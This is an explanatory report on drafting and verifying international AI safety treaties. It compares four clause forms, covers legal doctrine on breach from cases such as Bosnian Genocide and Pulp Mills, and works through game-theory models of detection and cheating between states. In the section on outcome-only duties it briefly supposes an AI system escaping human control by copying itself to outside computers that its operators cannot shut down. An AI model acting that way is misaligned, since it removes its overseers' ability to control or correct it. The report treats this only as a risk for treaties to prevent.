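# Prohibitions, Risk-Management Duties and Rights in AI Safety Treaties, and How Each Can Be Verified

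## What the forms of obligation are and what verification means

An AI safety treaty binds states to limit or supervise AI systems whose misuse or malfunction could cause harm on a very large scale. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and describes the dangers of malicious use, such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons, and of malfunction, which includes the possibility that humans lose control of an AI system.

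As of early December 2026, no binding treaty limits the development of frontier AI. The closest existing treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI, but adds that it created no duties aimed at general-purpose models for the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the convention's obligations are principles that each party puts into effect through its own law, and that each party can choose how to cover the private sector.

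In November 2026 the American broadcaster VOA reported, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Most frontier development takes place in their two countries. The US Treasury Secretary described the agreement to a television channel, but no written statement from the talks contained it, so neither government has agreed wording to hold the other to.

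Treaty texts with the same aim can be worded differently, and the wording affects whether anyone could tell that a state had broken them. Suppose the aim is that no training run (the computing process that produces an AI model) leads to a loss of human control. Negotiators could write this in at least four ways.

| | Wording | Form | What counts as a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | No state carries out or permits a training run above 10^24 FLOP. | Specific duty | A run above the figure |
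| (b) | Each state ensures, by any means it likes, that no AI system escapes human control. | Outcome-only duty | An escape |
| (c) | Each state makes its developers assess the risk of losing control and reduce it to an acceptable level. | Risk-management duty | Too little care |
| (d) | Any state may inspect a site in another state where it suspects dangerous training. | Discretionary right | The host's refusal of a proper inspection |

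### The four forms

A specific duty names the act that a state must perform or prevent. The ban in (a) is a negative duty, or prohibition, while a duty to report every large training run before it starts would be a positive one. An outcome-only duty fixes the result and leaves the state to choose the means. Under (b), a government could license its laboratories, restrict their chips, or do nothing, and it would be in compliance as long as no system escaped. A discretionary right lets a state act without requiring it to, so a state that never requests an inspection under (d) has not breached the clause. Only the host can breach such a clause, and only if the treaty also obliges it to admit inspectors.

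The risk-management duty (c) is the easiest to misclassify because, like the outcome-only duty (b), it is binding and leaves the means open, but it does not require the state to guarantee the result. If a developer takes every sensible precaution and its system still escapes, its government has broken (b) but has probably kept (c). If a developer skips the precautions and its system does not escape, its government has kept (b), but it has broken (c) if it let the carelessness pass. The standard of care is due diligence, which international law uses to judge whether a state did enough to prevent harm.

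Lawyers usually distinguish an "obligation of conduct" from an "obligation of result", but the meanings of these terms have shifted. According to *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the International Court of Justice uses the first for duties of best efforts and due diligence and the second for duties to achieve specific outcomes, including the adoption of national policies. On that usage, (c) is an obligation of conduct, while (a) and (b) would probably both be obligations of result, although an inspector would treat them very differently. In the 1970s, the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, worked with drafts that distinguished a duty to adopt "a specific course of conduct" from a duty to achieve "a particular result". In those drafts, "conduct" meant the act named in the obligation, so the ban in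 (a) would have been an obligation of conduct.

Verbs are also a poor guide to how specific a duty is. "Shall" only marks a duty as binding. "Each party shall keep AI under human control" binds as firmly as a numerical ban, but it specifies almost nothing an inspector would need to know. "Ensure" does not always introduce an outcome-only duty either. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which supplies the 10^24 figure, requires each party to "ensure" that all but small clusters of AI chips are in declared facilities. That is close to a specific duty because anyone can check an address.

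Real clauses also mix the forms. The same article of that draft requires "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips outside those facilities, which is a duty of care. It then provides that parties "may" conduct challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a site that one party demands because it suspects a breach), which is a right. Even a single rule can combine forms. One sample rule in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is a halt on developing or widely deploying a model while it would pose unmanageable security risks. The rule is worded as a prohibition, but whether it applies depends on a judgement about risk.

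### Computation as a stand-in for risk

The ban in (a) defines its limit in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^22 FLOP takes around one week on sixteen H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia makes. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then take about two years on the same sixteen chips, or a week on 1,600. The 10^24 limit is low by the standards of the field, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much.

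A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The rule can be a prohibition, a risk-management duty or a right, so a treaty with a threshold does not necessarily contain a ban. Scher and colleagues use 10^24 FLOP as a ceiling. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. They recommend a threshold above which audits begin, with a power to pause development if the risks are unacceptable.

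Training computation is a proxy for what a model can do, which is the actual concern. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but no one can confidently predict them before training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that an ideal agreement might let development proceed once a safety case has international approval. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They use training computation instead because the field's understanding of AI safety is too undeveloped to rely on safety cases. Models that take more computation to train tend to be more capable, but better algorithms and data extract more capability from the same computation over time. A threshold that looks cautious in one year may therefore be lax a few years later unless somebody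 has the power to revise it.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses when states should relax a limit on training, and notes that a condition that accurately captures the remaining risk is usually harder to verify than a crude one. The same trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification applies to the four wordings.

### What an inspector would have to see

To verify the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, the inspector has to establish how much computation a run used or will use. Evidence exists during training, and beforehand if developers must declare their plans, so a breach can be detected well before any harm. The parties could still disagree about how to apply the ban. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers already disagree over whether a threshold should count only the initial training or also later enhancement and use. A run spread across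 five sites might count as one run or five. And if a company exceeds the limit without its government's knowledge, it is unclear whether the state has "permitted" the run. These are mostly questions of definition, which negotiators can settle in an annex before anyone is under suspicion. Scher and colleagues say numerical caps are common in treaties for this reason, since they prevent disputes that qualitative language would invite.

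To verify a breach of the duty to prevent any escape from control, an inspector has to observe the escape itself, perhaps a system that has copied itself to outside computers and that its operators cannot shut down. Conclusive evidence comes only after the failure, when, in the worst case, nobody may be able to act on it. Before then, a state can take any risk without breaching the clause's wording, and other states can point only to a danger. Afterwards, they could argue about whether a system that its operators recovered within an hour had "escaped", or about which state is responsible for a model built by a company in one country and run by hackers in another. The clause's advantage is that it covers every route to disaster, including small training runs and methods that no one has yet invented, and a developer cannot satisfy it by staying just under a numerical threshold.

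Verifying a duty to assess and reduce risk means examining records and decisions to see whether the developer tested for dangerous abilities, whether anyone with authority acted on the results, and whether the regulator ever checked. Much of this evidence is available before harm occurs. It may not settle whether the duty was met, because two governments could agree on every fact in the file and still disagree on whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Tests cannot currently resolve that disagreement. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also record a disagreement about the burden of proof. One researcher assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, while others hold that the developer should have to show that it is safe. A clause like (c) does not specify who bears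 that burden. A government could also read its closing words, "reduce it to an acceptable level", as a promise about the level, which would make the clause an outcome-only duty, with risk instead of escape as the outcome.

A right to inspect produces evidence only if a state uses it. Compliance then depends on whether the host let the inspectors in, how quickly, and what it allowed them to see. The inspection can take place before any harm occurs if the state requests it in time. The host could object that the suspicion was flimsy, that the site lay outside the treaty, or that the visit would expose military secrets. An inspection right also needs to be paired with a duty, because on its own it sets no rule for the site to break. Inspectors could find a training run of 10^26 FLOP and have no violation to report.

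### Verification, enforcement and two kinds of error

Verification means gathering and judging evidence so that one party can be justifiably confident that another is complying. Scher and Thiergart similarly define it as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the state trying to demonstrate its compliance the Prover and the state examining the evidence the Verifier. Under many agreements, each state is both. Some methods, such as satellite imagery, work without the Prover's help, but Harack and colleagues think these are of limited use for rules on what chips compute. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Martin and Kelly (2026),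 in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also hold that constraints on frontier development can be framed in a way that allows verification and independent audit.

Enforcement is what other parties or an institution do once they find or suspect a breach. A treaty can provide for verification without enforcement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches such an agreement, in which states fit AI chips with hardware that can demonstrate compliance but does not enforce the rules. A state that broke the rules would face retaliation through other channels, probably including other states' refusal to keep complying. Finke assumes something similar: where states cannot switch off one another's AI development, the main reason to comply is the damage that a violation would do to a state's reputation. In either case, someone must first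 decide that the evidence amounts to a breach. That decision follows almost directly from the measurement under the 10^24 ban, but it takes most of the effort under the risk-management duty.

Verification can produce two kinds of error. A missed violation is a breach that the Verifier fails to detect, such as a banned training run that a state has split among many small sites. A false alarm is a finding of breach where none occurred, as when inspectors mistake a permitted workload for training. With the same evidence, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and when violations are rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. In an invented example, inspectors screen 1,000 computing sites, two of which host a banned run, with a test that flags 90 per cent of sites hosting a banned run and 5 per cent of the rest. They should expect about 50 false alarms and fewer than two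 true ones, so roughly one flag in 29 would be a real violation. A treaty that imposed sanctions after every flag would probably not last long, but the same test might be quite useful if a flag led only to a closer look.

The two terms apply more clearly to some of the four wordings than to others. Under the 10^24 ban, an alarm can be checked against a fact, since the run either exceeded the figure or did not. Under the risk-management duty there may be no such fact, and what one government calls a false alarm, another may call a correct finding that the first refuses to accept. Under the outcome-only duty, there is no violation for inspectors to miss until a system escapes.

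Both errors also differ from a badly chosen rule. If a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP produced a system that its makers could not control, inspectors who passed the run would not have missed a violation, because it complied with (a). Better monitoring would not have helped. The parties would have had to lower the threshold or add another duty.

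## How legal doctrine defines a breach of each form

To establish a breach of international law, a claimant must show that conduct is attributable to a state and that it falls short of the state's obligations. Attribution is difficult for frontier AI because private companies train most of the models, and a state is not ordinarily responsible for what companies do. Treaty drafters can address this by giving the state its own duty, such as a duty to stop companies on its territory from starting banned training runs. Whether the state breached that duty then depends on how much it was required to do, which lawyers usually analyze by distinguishing obligations of conduct from obligations of result.

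### Why the 2001 articles dropped the distinction

The distinction comes from civil law, the family of legal systems that includes French law. A doctor who agrees to treat a patient owes conduct, since no doctor can promise a cure, while a carrier who agrees to deliver a parcel owes a result. Roberto Ago, who led the International Law Commission's work on state responsibility in the 1970s, wrote a version of the distinction into draft Articles 20 (conduct), 21 (result) and 23 (duties to prevent a given event).

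Ago reversed the civil-law meaning of "obligation of conduct" by using it for a duty to perform a named act, as one member of the International Law Commission, Awn Al-Khasawneh, complained in the *Summary record of the 2574th meeting* (1999). In civil law, an obligation of conduct is only a duty to try, so it is lighter than an obligation of result. In Ago's scheme it became the heavier of the two, because the state had to follow a set course as well as reach the aim. The scheme also classed duties of prevention as obligations of result, although they are nearly always duties to try.

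James Crawford, who later took over Ago's role, wanted to delete all three articles. No court had ever cited them, though some had mentioned the distinction itself. He also thought they belonged to a different project, because they classified obligations while the Commission was codifying the consequences of breaking them. He thought the French government had made the best case for deletion, even though the distinction came from France's own legal tradition.

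A sizeable minority wanted to keep some mention of the distinction. Bruno Simma told the International Law Commission that it had become almost commonplace among governments as well as academics. Others thought it could help determine when a breach occurred. Under the final articles of 2001, a state breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires, whatever the obligation's character. In its commentary, the Commission accepts that the distinction may help determine when a breach has occurred, but attaches no specific consequences to it.

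A claimant gains no extra remedy by calling the risk-management duty in (c) an obligation of conduct. The label mostly helps a court decide what evidence to ask for, which is probably why courts still use it.

### What the leading decisions asked claimants to prove

In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), Bosnia and Herzegovina argued on several grounds that the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, now Serbia, was responsible for the massacres at Srebrenica in July 1995. To attribute the killings to Yugoslavia on the basis of control, Bosnia had to show that Yugoslavia had instructed the killers or had "effective control" over the operation itself. Bosnia could not show either, although Yugoslavia had given the Bosnian Serbs substantial support and paid some of their officers. The complicity claim also failed, because the evidence did not show conclusively that Yugoslavia knew of the Bosnian Serb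 commanders' decision to kill when they made it.

Bosnia succeeded on the duty to prevent genocide, where it had less to prove. The International Court of Justice treats this duty as an obligation of conduct, which a state breaches if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped prevent genocide. Bosnia therefore did not have to show that any particular measure would have worked. Yugoslavia had unusual influence over the perpetrators through political, military and financial links. Its leaders could hardly have been unaware of a serious risk, and they did nothing.

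The word "manifestly" protects states that made some effort. Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, notes that courts usually work out the content of such duties through their case law, and asks why this Court did not. By analogy, a government that subsidises an AI laboratory would not be responsible for everything the laboratory does, but it could breach a duty to prevent by doing nothing. Having a weak regulator might be enough to avoid a "manifest" failure.

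*Pulp Mills* (2010) is useful for comparing forms because the dispute involved both specific duties and a duty of care. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on their shared river. Argentina won its procedural claim because Uruguay had authorised the mills without first going through the required notification, but it lost its pollution claim because the evidence did not show that Uruguay had been careless or that the working mill had harmed the river. The missing notification could be proved from documents and dates, while the pollution claim depended on contested science.

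The Court nonetheless specified some of what the duty of care requires. A state must adopt appropriate rules, enforce them with a certain vigilance, and monitor both public and private operators. It must also assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant cross-border harm. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) treats carrying out this assessment as a specific result that a state must achieve as part of acting diligently. An inspector can check whether an assessment exists even if people disagree about how good it had to be.

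The third decision came from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It concerned deep-seabed mining beyond national jurisdiction, where a company may operate only if a state sponsors it. The law of the sea convention gives sponsoring states a "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors comply. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the judges read this as a duty to "deploy adequate means" and do the utmost to secure compliance, not as a guarantee that every contractor would comply. A claimant would therefore have to show the state's own failure as well as the contractor's. The convention also shields a sponsoring state from liability for damage if it has adopted laws and administrative measures "reasonably appropriate for securing compliance".

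This reading creates a problem for the outcome-only duty in (b), under which each state "ensures" that no AI system escapes human control. A court that followed the Chamber could find that a government had complied, despite an escape, because it had regulated its laboratories properly. Negotiators who want the outcome-only form would be wise to specify that a state is in breach if a system escapes, however much care the state took.

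In addition to the duty of care, the Chamber listed "direct obligations" that the sponsoring state owes in its own right, including duties to assist the International Seabed Authority and to conduct environmental impact assessments. Complying with these obligations also counts as evidence of diligence. An AI treaty could use the same structure, with a general duty to control developers and a short list of acts that every government must perform.

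The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states owe in general on climate change, so nobody had to prove a breach for the court to give its July 2025 opinion. The American Society of International Law reports that the judges were unanimous and that parties to the Paris Agreement must "act with due diligence" in taking climate measures. Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations* adds that the duty includes regulating private actors and arises under other sources of law as well as the climate treaties. IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* describes the 1.5°C temperature target as legally binding, but no one could tell from a missed global target which government had failed to do its part. The opinion also treats adopting national policies as an obligation of result, according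 to A&O Shearman's summary, so a state with no policy is easier to fault than one with a weak policy.

### How much care is enough

ITLOS called due diligence "a variable concept" whose content may change with scientific or technological knowledge and with the risk of the activity. The required care rises from prospecting for minerals to exploration to exploitation, because each stage is generally riskier than the last. A state must also act when the science is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

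Coco and Dias draw a similar rule from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders. The articles cover activities with a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. States must take more care when the possible harm is worse, and they must keep up with technological change. If courts applied this to frontier AI, a government could not defend its conduct in 2028 by pointing to safety tests that experts had thought adequate in 2026. A claimant also could not use later knowledge to judge a decision made in 2026. An inspector's file would need to include what the government knew at the time and what other regulators were then doing.

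It is less clear whether poorer states are held to a lower standard. In *Deep Seabed Mining*, Poisel reads the 2011 opinion as setting the highest standards for all sponsoring states, whatever their finances. Coco and Dias think states need only do what is reasonable for their capacity, provided they acquire a minimum apparatus of government. The climate opinion also refers to states' "respective capabilities". For AI, the answer would matter most for a small country that hosts a large data centre but has nobody qualified to supervise it.

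### When a breach begins

Some duties of conduct are breached only if harm occurs. In 1978, Ago proposed to the International Law Commission that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs after the state has failed to act to prevent it. Some members feared that this would make states guarantee the result. Ago replied that such duties are not normally absolute, so the event is not a breach unless the state was also careless (International Law Commission, 1978).

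The 2001 articles kept the point about timing in Article 14, under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs. In *Bosnian Genocide* the Court likewise held that a state can breach the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. Longobardo (2019), in *L’obbligo di prevenzione del genocidio*, observes that legal writers have paid little attention to what treating this as a duty of conduct implies for the commission of a wrongful act.

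A reckless government could go years without breaching a duty to "prevent loss of control" if, by luck, no loss of control occurred. Drafters can avoid this gap by requiring the precaution itself. If a treaty obliges states to require a risk assessment before training starts, the breach occurs when training starts without one.

A prohibition may not cover preparation for the prohibited act. In a dispute over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia committed the breach when it diverted the river, not during the earlier construction works, which it could still have abandoned. On that reasoning, building a data centre large enough for a banned training run would not by itself violate a ban on the run, so a treaty meant to stop such preparation would have to prohibit it too.

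Some breaches also continue over time while others end at once, which affects whether there is still a breach to stop. A state that fails to prevent air pollution remains in breach for as long as the pollution continues. A state that fails to prevent the publication of a secret may not remain in breach afterward, because publication defeats the purpose of the duty. A leak of a dangerous model's parameters looks more like the publication of a secret.

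Applied to the four sample clauses, the doctrine gives roughly the following results.

| Clause | What a claimant would have to prove | When the breach begins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP | The size of the run, and that the state carried it out or permitted it | When the run passes the limit |
| (b) No escape from human control | The escape, and possibly the state's lack of care if a court reads "ensures" as ITLOS did | At the escape |
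| (c) Assess and reduce the risk | What the state knew, what it required of developers, and why that was too little | When the state fails to impose or enforce the precaution, unless a court treats the clause as a duty to prevent an event |
| (d) Right to inspect | A proper request, and a refusal by a host with a duty to admit inspectors | At the refusal |

### Precision, delegation and the cost of writing rules

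A framework from political science helps explain why (c) is hard to apply even though it binds as firmly as (a). *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) grades legal commitments on three scales, and a commitment can be high on one and low on another. Obligation is how far the commitment legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation is how far the parties let third parties interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

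Clauses (a), (b) and (c) would all be high on obligation in a binding treaty. Clause (a) is also precise, provided an annex specifies how to count the computation. Clause (b) is precise about the aim but does not specify the means, and "escapes human control" still needs a definition. Clause (c) is the least precise, so delegation matters most there. If an international body can decide what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, a state can find out in advance whether it is complying. Without such a body, each government judges itself and its rivals by its own idea of acceptable risk.

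Under clause (d), only the host can owe a duty, which may be strict and precise, such as admitting inspectors within a set number of hours. Much then depends on who judges the request. The requesting state judges its own suspicion if it need only "suspect" dangerous training, but the parties have delegated that judgement if a neutral panel must approve the request.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, compares a rule such as a numerical speed limit with a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed". Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to apply, both for the court and for everyone who has to predict its decision. The more often a situation arises, the more sense it makes to use a rule, because lawmakers write it once, while people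 would have to argue about a standard each time.

On this analysis, (a) takes a lot of work to negotiate and little to apply, which suits a treaty that covers hundreds of similar training runs a year. If the treaty covers five very different runs, case-by-case judgement under (c) might take less work. Fast technical change weakens the case for (a), because the parties have to rewrite it whenever better algorithms make the threshold obsolete. Clause (b) is easy to write, and a flagrant escape would be easy to classify, but every government still has to work out how to prevent one. In (d), a fixed deadline for admitting inspectors is a rule, while a requirement of "reasonable suspicion" would be a standard.

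Kaplow's argument fits catastrophic AI risk imperfectly because he analysed legal systems in which courts can apply a standard after the event and people can anticipate their decisions. There may be no such court for disputes between states, and a ruling after a serious loss of control may come too late to matter. A treaty could require an outside body to apply the standard before approving each potentially dangerous run, but the parties would then have to pay for a review of every such run, including the harmless ones.

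### Whether existing law already requires states to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate catastrophic AI risk, even without a new treaty. They derive this duty from the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. They hold that the probability of human extinction from AI is uncertain but not zero, and that under the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not excuse delay when the harm may be irreversible.

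The contentious step is treating precaution as a binding duty. A chamber of ITLOS described the precautionary approach in the 1992 Rio Declaration as a non-binding statement that mining regulations had turned into an obligation for seabed activities. The declaration concerns "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation", not measures to prevent human extinction. The chamber also said that precaution is an integral part of due diligence. This supports the narrower claim that a state already under a duty of care cannot ignore plausible warnings, but it does not show where that duty comes from.

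Druzin and colleagues try to ground that duty in the right to life, and Coco and Dias offer some support. Coco and Dias argue that a risk of harm can be enough to trigger a state's duty to protect human rights, and that a government cannot use AI's unpredictability as an excuse, because it is already well known. But these duties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction and only arguably extend abroad, while an AI disaster could easily start in one country and kill people in another.

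In a 2021 chapter largely about military AI, Coco and Dias rely on two general principles for harm across borders. The first, from the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in *Corfu Channel*, forbids a state to let others use its territory against the rights of other states, but applies only if the state knew, or should have known, of the act. The second, the no-harm principle, requires a state to prevent and redress significant harm to other countries, and a mere risk may be enough to trigger it.

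Coco and Dias acknowledge that some lawyers doubt whether the no-harm principle extends beyond the environment. The International Law Commission's articles on the subject cover only physical uses of territory with physical effects abroad. Coco and Dias answer that the principle grew out of disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and that states have since accepted some non-physical harm, such as lost revenue. Their answer is plausible for a cyberattack that shuts down another country's power grid. It is harder to apply to a model whose developers merely cannot rule out dangerous behavior, because they say both principles require actual harm before there is a breach.

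Samuel argues in *The Legal Character of Due Diligence* that courts and scholars tend to confuse due diligence as a standard with due diligence as an obligation. Only the breach of an obligation makes a state responsible. Coco and Dias largely accept this distinction, since they describe due diligence as a standard of conduct within a "patchwork" of separate duties. A claimant would therefore have to identify the particular duty that a government had broken.

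Even a successful claim might not settle much, because a duty to "regulate AI" leaves open whether a government must ban certain training runs, license laboratories or only ask for safety reports. Coco and Dias propose impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and human involvement. Their strongest proposal is that states should avoid machine learning when nobody can explain a system's decisions, and perhaps return to older, rule-based programs. Few governments are likely to accept that existing law requires this. The existing-law argument seems better suited to faulting a state that has done nothing than to choosing among measures a treaty might contain.

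Even if a court accepted the whole argument, its judgment would not show that states comply. Courts rule only on disputes that a state chose to bring and that they have power to hear, so their judgments leave out undetected breaches and most ordinary compliance. *Bosnian Genocide* shows that a state can owe a duty and fail to perform it. In April 1993, the International Court of Justice ordered Yugoslavia to ensure that armed groups under its influence committed no genocide. The genocide at Srebrenica followed two years later, and in 2007 the Court found that Yugoslavia had failed to prevent it.

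## Strategic models of detection and punishment

A government that is tempted to cheat on an AI treaty has to compare what it could gain with what it would lose if other states noticed. Let G be its gain from cheating undetected, S its loss if other states catch it and respond, and d the probability that they do, with G and S both measured against the payoff from complying. On average, cheating is worth (1 − d)G − dS, so it fails to pay when

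d > G/(G + S).

If a state gains 10 units from undetected cheating and loses 30 when caught, the probability of detection must exceed 0.25 to deter it. Inspectors could therefore miss most violations and still deter them, as long as the would-be cheater expects a severe response. If nobody would respond, cheating is worthwhile unless the cheater is certain to be caught and lose its gain.

Severe penalties can only partly make up for poor inspection. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on Fox News that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). If the chance of detection were as low as 1 per cent, the penalty would have to be at least 99 times the gain to deter cheating, and few governments would believe a threat of that size.

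Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to a pause in frontier development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the example, each country receives a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful secret advance, and 1.0 from the open race that follows if the other country catches it in time. The gain from cheating, G, is therefore 0.7 and the loss from being caught, S, is 1.5, so a detection probability of about 32 per cent is enough to deter cheating. At that level of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times what either country would be willing to pay for.

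Detection also has to come in time. In Gan's model, a follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen position. If it starts two years in, it needs less than six, because both countries have kept adding computing power. A shorter window requires more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the parties. A two-month delay between detecting a violation and responding to it moves that point up to month 11. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it back to about month 32, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the model's payoffs for illustration, so the dates mean little, but a treaty may well need faster inspections in its third year than in its first.

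### When the prize looks decisive

If S stays at 30 and G rises from 10 to 270, the required detection probability rises from 25 to 90 per cent. A decisive lead could also reduce S, since other states may be unable to punish a country that has gained a lasting military advantage.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models this case. Let U be the value of winning an AI race, relative to 1 for staying in the agreement, p the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the probability that the first state to cheat would win if there were no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing, and both sides race once one of them detects cheating. Cheating then fails to pay when

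U(1 − p)w < 1.

With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the agreement is stable if w is below 74 per cent. With U = 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent, so even a small head start could make cheating worthwhile. Fast detection helps by keeping w close to a half. If p exceeds 1 − 1/U, cheating does not pay even for a state that is sure to win the race. The paper gives this cutoff as 1/U, which does not follow from its inequality. If the prize is worth ten times as much as cooperation, the paper's cutoff is a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, while the inequality gives 90 per cent.

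Governments' beliefs about how decisive winning the race would be also affect whether they want a treaty at all. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Their formulas imply that equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty will both race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, each prefers to pause only if the other does too, so this is where verification could help most. If the winner's advantage is 70 per cent of the maximum, this middle range runs from about 0.8 to 5.9 times the value of winning safely. The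 model does not include inspections or penalties, so it cannot show how to keep a state in a treaty.

A state that is behind may gain less from freezing everyone's position. In Gan's model, the agreement lasts about 11 months instead of 19 if the leader would win 55 per cent of the control at stake in a race instead of half. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. In these models' terms, such a threat makes refusing a deal less attractive, but it does not by itself reduce the temptation to cheat later.

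In both Gan's model and the hardware paper, punishment means going back to racing, which also endangers the punisher. When Gan replaces the model's illustrative risks with those of the scenario it is based on, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than resume racing. Its threat to race is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. The hardware paper finds that a higher risk of catastrophe makes agreements more stable, but it assumes that the other side always retaliates. If the risk is high, a treaty probably needs penalties that do not involve training more powerful models.

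Analysts disagree about whether restraint is rational. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is rational for each state. Nobody has measured the payoffs that would settle this disagreement. Gan, Roussel and colleagues, and the hardware paper all treat each country as a single rational player facing one rival, which leaves out elections, company lobbying and third countries. Gan also assumes that every finding of cheating is correct.

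### What an alarm proves

How much an alarm proves depends on the form of the duty. Suppose that 5 per cent of inspected states are cheating. A numerical check on a training ban catches 90 per cent of cheaters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other states. An audit of risk management flags 50 per cent of cheaters and 20 per cent of other states, because competent auditors disagree about how much care is enough. These figures are illustrative. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged state is cheating by dividing the true alarms by all alarms:

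Numerical check: (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.83

Process audit: (0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.12

| | Numerical check | Process audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True alarms per 1,000 inspections | 45 | 25 |
| False alarms per 1,000 inspections | about 10 | 190 |
| Chance that an alarm is true | 83% | 12% |
| Share of alarms that states must punish to deter cheating | 28% | 71% |

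The last row uses the same G = 10 and S = 30 and assumes that a wrongly punished state also loses 30. If states punish a share q of the audit's alarms, cheating is worth 10 − 20q on average and complying is worth −6q, so deterrence requires q to exceed 10/14. The audit could deter cheating in principle, but only if governments punished most flagged states knowing that 88 per cent of those flagged were innocent.

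Governments also find it hard to agree on punishment after an ambiguous alarm, because they start with different suspicions. If the audit flags a rival, a government that thought cheating 50 per cent likely will raise its estimate to 71 per cent, while an ally that started at 5 per cent will raise its own to 12 per cent. If the numerical check flagged the rival instead, their estimates would rise to 99 and 83 per cent, and they could probably act together. Sanctions also cost the states that impose them, so an ally that wants to keep trading has a reason to prefer the innocent explanation.

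Mistaken punishment can end cooperation even if every state complies. If inspectors run the numerical check on one compliant state every month and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within five years is 45 per cent. If they run the audit every month instead, the chance is 93 per cent within one year. A treaty would be unlikely to last if its parties resumed racing after the first alarm. The punished state might also retaliate, which its accusers could take as proof of guilt.

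Responding to an alarm with a second, different check would be safer. If the numerical check could test the same suspicion independently and also flagged the state, the probability of cheating would rise from 12 to 92 per cent. The hardware paper suggests that a state caught in a violation could temporarily accept more intrusive inspection to rebuild trust, and a wrongly accused state could do the same.

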